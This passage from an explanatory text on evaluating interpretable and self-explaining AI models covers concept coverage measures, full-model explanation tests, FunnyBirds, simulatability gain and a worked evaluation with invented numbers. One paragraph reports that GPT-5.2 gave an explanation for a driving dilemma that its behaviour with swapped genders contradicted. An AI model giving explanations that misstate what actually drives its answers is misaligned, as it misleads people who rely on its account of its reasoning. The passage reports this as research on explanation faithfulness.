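In Steerling-8B, each output score is a sum of concept terms and a remainder, so deleting a term changes the score by exactly that term's value. But Madsen and colleagues steer the model by adding a concept's direction to earlier layers. The later layers then recompute everything, so the original sum no longer predicts the result exactly. A late checkpoint from the first phase of training did not steer reliably, even though its scores were still exact sums. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the absence of steering during training.

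Coverage needs careful reading too. If *k* is the total contribution of the named concepts to an output score, *u* that of the unnamed concepts and *ρ* the remainder, the measure is

$$\text{concept contribution}=\frac{|k|+|u|}{|k|+|u|+|\rho|}$$

The measure counts unnamed concepts as explained, and Steerling-8B has three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones. In an invented example where named concepts contribute 2, unnamed ones 6.8 and the remainder 1.2, the measure would be 0.88, about what Steerling-8B achieves, although named concepts supplied only a fifth of the total. Removing the remainder would raise the measure to 1 without naming any more concepts.

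Madsen and colleagues tested interpretation by showing nine annotators lists of the words most characteristic of text tagged with each of 100 concepts. The annotators named each list and rated how clearly it formed a concept. They recognised a concept in 55% of their responses and judged the list incoherent in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, annotators then rated possible names without knowing who or what had written them. The library's machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, other annotators' names 3.50, and the names of similar but different concepts 2.72 or less.

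This is good evidence that the names suit the tagged text, but the study didn't involve the model's own variables. For those, a language model rated how well each concept's name fits the words the concept promotes most strongly, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. Even a perfect score would not rule out that a "sports" variable also encodes gender, because the rating covers only the top words.

### A hypothesis for every part

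Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, propose a test for the whole model instead of selected variables. They treat a model as a graph of operations. For every part and every combination of parts, someone must state a hypothesis about what it does and support it with evidence that the intended audience accepts, such as a derivation or an experiment. For example, if one part computes a risk from age and another computes a risk from blood pressure, people still need to know whether the model adds or multiplies the two risks.

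Merry and colleagues did this for PREDICT, a model of five-year cardiovascular risk that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use. They explained its 12 predictors one by one, then four groups of predictors, then how the groups combine. The hypothesis for age, for instance, is that each additional year raises the risk by 7–8%, and the evidence is the model's coefficient.

A regression with 10,000 features would probably fail the test, even though each coefficient is as clear as in PREDICT. Saying that all 10,000 features add up is true but tells people very little, unless the features fall into meaningful groups. A dense neural network does worse, because nothing in its structure indicates which parts to explain. One with just 336 connections has 2<sup>336</sup>, or about 10<sup>101</sup>, possible subsets of connections. That is far too many to search blindly, but an explanation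 may still exist. Merry and colleagues accept this and present their test as sufficient but not necessary.

The additive loan model would probably pass, since people can read its points tables, its ten groups and the final sum. ProtoPNet and the bird concept bottleneck would not pass today, because people can explain their last layers but nobody has supplied hypotheses for every part of the image networks underneath. A model that passes would still need to be tested for accuracy, because the evidence for passing concerns only the model, and a fully explained model can still be wrong about the world.

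### Twelve properties

Nauta and colleagues take a broader view and list twelve properties of a good explanation, several of which depend on the user:

| Property | Question |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Is the explanation faithful to the model? |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour does it cover? |
| Consistency | Do identical inputs get identical explanations? |
| Continuity | Do similar inputs get similar explanations? |
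| Contrastivity | Does it show why the model chose this class over another? |
| Covariate complexity | Do people understand the features it uses? |
| Compactness | Is it short enough? |
| Composition | Is its format clear? |
| Confidence | Does it give reliable information about uncertainty? |
| Context | Does it suit the user's needs and expertise? |
| Coherence | Does it fit what people already know? |
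| Controllability | Can users correct it or interact with it? |

Nauta and colleagues also match existing tests to these properties. They count predictive performance, which includes accuracy, only towards the part of completeness that concerns the model's outputs. Even this group, which comes closest to endorsing accuracy as a measure, therefore treats it as covering only part of one of the twelve properties.

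Some properties conflict. An explanation that shows a single relevant pixel is compact and may be correct, but is unlikely to be complete. Nauta and colleagues therefore recommend combining several tests, but 73 of the papers they reviewed measured only one property, most often coherence, which is another term for plausibility. Ji and colleagues found a similar pattern for self-explaining networks in 2025, with most evaluations covering either faithfulness or stability. They also recommend checking how the parts of an explanation relate to each other, since ten nearly identical prototypes explain little more than one. *EXCODER* (2026), which classifies time series, shows that broader evaluation is feasible by testing for correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity and coherence.

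One test in the collection is specifically for built-in explanations. The experimenter replaces the explanation inside the network with a random one and checks whether the output changes. If it doesn't, the network wasn't using the explanation. If it does, the network was using the explanation, but the test doesn't show what the explanation means. For example, L2X, which encoded each digit in the position of one pixel, would presumably pass easily, because a pixel in a random position would signal a different digit.

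### Images with known causes

Synthetic data make it easier to check what an explanation should contain. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) provides 50,500 generated pictures of 50 artificial bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, and researchers can remove any of these parts from a picture. The training set includes birds with missing parts, and if the remaining parts fit several species, all of them count as correct labels. A picture of a bird without a beak therefore resembles the training data, unlike a photograph with a grey rectangle over the beak.

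Since the researchers know which sets of parts identify each species, they can compare the explanation with them. For a correctly classified picture, let *P* be the parts that the explanation marks as important and *S*<sub>1</sub>, *S*<sub>2</sub>, … the sets that are enough to identify the species. The score is

$$\max_i\frac{|P\cap S_i|}{|S_i|}$$

Suppose the beak and tail together are enough to identify a species, and so are the wings and feet. An explanation that marks the beak and eyes contains half of the first set and none of the second, so it scores 0.5. One that marks all five parts scores 1, so Hesse and colleagues use a separate score to penalise irrelevant parts.

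An explanation that marks the beak and tail also scores 1, even if the network used the wings and feet. The known causes are causes of the label, not necessarily of the network's prediction, and a network can be perfectly accurate using either pair of parts. Removing parts can reveal this error. If the network still recognises the species without its beak and tail, the explanation did not identify what the prediction depended on.

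Hesse and colleagues report accuracy for the limited purpose of catching models that are easy to explain only because they are too simple for the task. High accuracy also justifies the assumption that the network uses at least one of the sufficient sets. A network that responds to the whole picture could be rated well for explanations that highlight everything, so they also count how many background objects can be removed without lowering the network's score for the species by 5% or more.

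Hesse and colleagues' tests can compare heat maps with prototypes because they convert every explanation into importance scores for the five parts. The researchers warn that there may be no single correct way to convert them, so comparisons between different types of explanation are never entirely fair.

### Predicting what the model will do next

Explanations should also help people anticipate a model's behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure this with simulatability gain. An observer sees a question and the model's answer, then predicts the model's answer to a similar question. The observer does this once without the model's explanation and once with it. If *A* is the share of correct predictions, then

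$$\text{gain}=A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}},\qquad \text{normalized gain}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

If observers are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, they gain 6 points out of a possible 20, so the normalized gain is 0.3. A negative gain means the explanations are misleading. The baseline without explanations matters because observers can often guess the second answer from the first. Kim and colleagues' studies of prototype networks lacked such a baseline.

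Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models from 2025 on seven datasets, on topics such as heart disease and income. They mostly used real records that differed from the original in at most two features, because invented variations can be medically impossible. Five language models served as observers. Every tested model's explanations helped the observers, with normalized gains of 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones.

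But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men.

These language models are not self-explaining networks, but the measure works for any explanation. It would have revealed the problem with the SENN digit, where erasing the stroke lowered the score far less than the explanation implied. A person who trusted the explanation would often predict such cases wrongly. The result depends on which similar inputs the researchers choose, and good predictions don't prove that the person understands how the model computes its answers.

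### A worked evaluation

This example uses invented numbers. A select-then-predict network reads 1,000 test film reviews, half of them positive, and keeps 10% of the words. An independent evaluator, trained on random selections of words as in EVAL-X, then classifies the same reviews from the words the network kept.

| Measurement | Correct |
|---|---|
| Opaque network, full text | 95% |
| Select-then-predict network | 93% |
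| Evaluator, selected words | 60% |
| Evaluator, equally many random words | 58% |

The first two numbers show that selecting words leads to 20 extra mistakes in 1,000 reviews. A reader who saw only these numbers would conclude that a tenth of the words is nearly enough to classify a review and that the network has found the right tenth.

The evaluator's 60% accuracy contradicts this. The network's own predictor classifies 930 reviews correctly, while the evaluator classifies only 600 correctly from the same words. Since the predictor was trained alongside the selector, the selector is probably encoding the label in its choice of words. The evaluator may also be inaccurate on short fragments. To check, one could give it equally short passages chosen by human annotators. If it classified 85% of those correctly, the shortness of the text would not explain the 60%.

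The 58% shows that the selected words add little. They are worth only 2 points more than random ones, or 20 reviews, and with a test set of this size that difference could easily be chance. The control also helps prevent a high score from being mistaken for success. An evaluator score of 85% would be unimpressive if random words scored 84%, as might happen with long and repetitive reviews. The random selections should have the same form as the real ones, so if the selector keeps whole phrases, the control should too.

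Suppose that a second network is 90% accurate and the evaluator reaches 86% accuracy using its selections. It makes 30 more mistakes than the first, so a developer who compared accuracies would reject it. But its selected words contain most of the information needed for the prediction, and a person who reads them learns something about the review. Both networks satisfy nativeness, since both predictors use the selected words. The first network fails on interpretation because people will wrongly assume that the meaning of the words mattered.

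The evaluator's score is only indirect evidence of what the network's predictor does. A more direct test is to keep the selected positions but fill them with words from other reviews. If the predictor's answer rarely changes, it is relying on the positions. Frequent changes show that it uses the words, though these could still be a code for the label.

### Whether the tests repeat the problems of post-hoc measures

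Many of these tests delete or replace part of the input, which is what made the faithfulness scores of post-hoc explanations hard to trust. A developer who chose a self-explaining network to avoid those scores could fairly object that these tests have the same problem. The evaluator is a second model with its own faults, and the networks may react strangely to altered inputs.

Madsen and colleagues have a good reply to the complaint about strange inputs. The developers of a self-explaining network can include masked inputs in its training from the start. Steerling-8B learns by filling in masked words, and the share of masked words varies from one block of text to the next, so a missing word is a normal input for it. The tests require no retraining, so they apply to the model that people use. Training on masked inputs can reduce accuracy only slightly, as it did in Hase and colleagues' experiments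 on text.

The masks have to be random, however, as they are for REAL-X's predictor. L2X also trained its predictor on masked images, but its selector produced the masks.

Masked training also doesn't cover every intervention. For each input word, Steerling-8B computes an importance score by moving gradually from the mask's internal representation to the word's and adding up the gradients along the way. In training, a word is either masked or present, so the model trained only on the two ends of this path, not on the blends in between. Madsen and colleagues nevertheless describe the path as one through states that the model trained on.

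Masking also doesn't settle whether to test for sufficiency or necessity. In the review with two damning words, "dreadful" would still be sufficient but not necessary for a model trained on millions of masked reviews. And masking words at random can't show whether a variable called "sports" also encodes gender. Testing for that requires texts in which sports and gender vary independently, and someone has to suspect the connection before collecting them.
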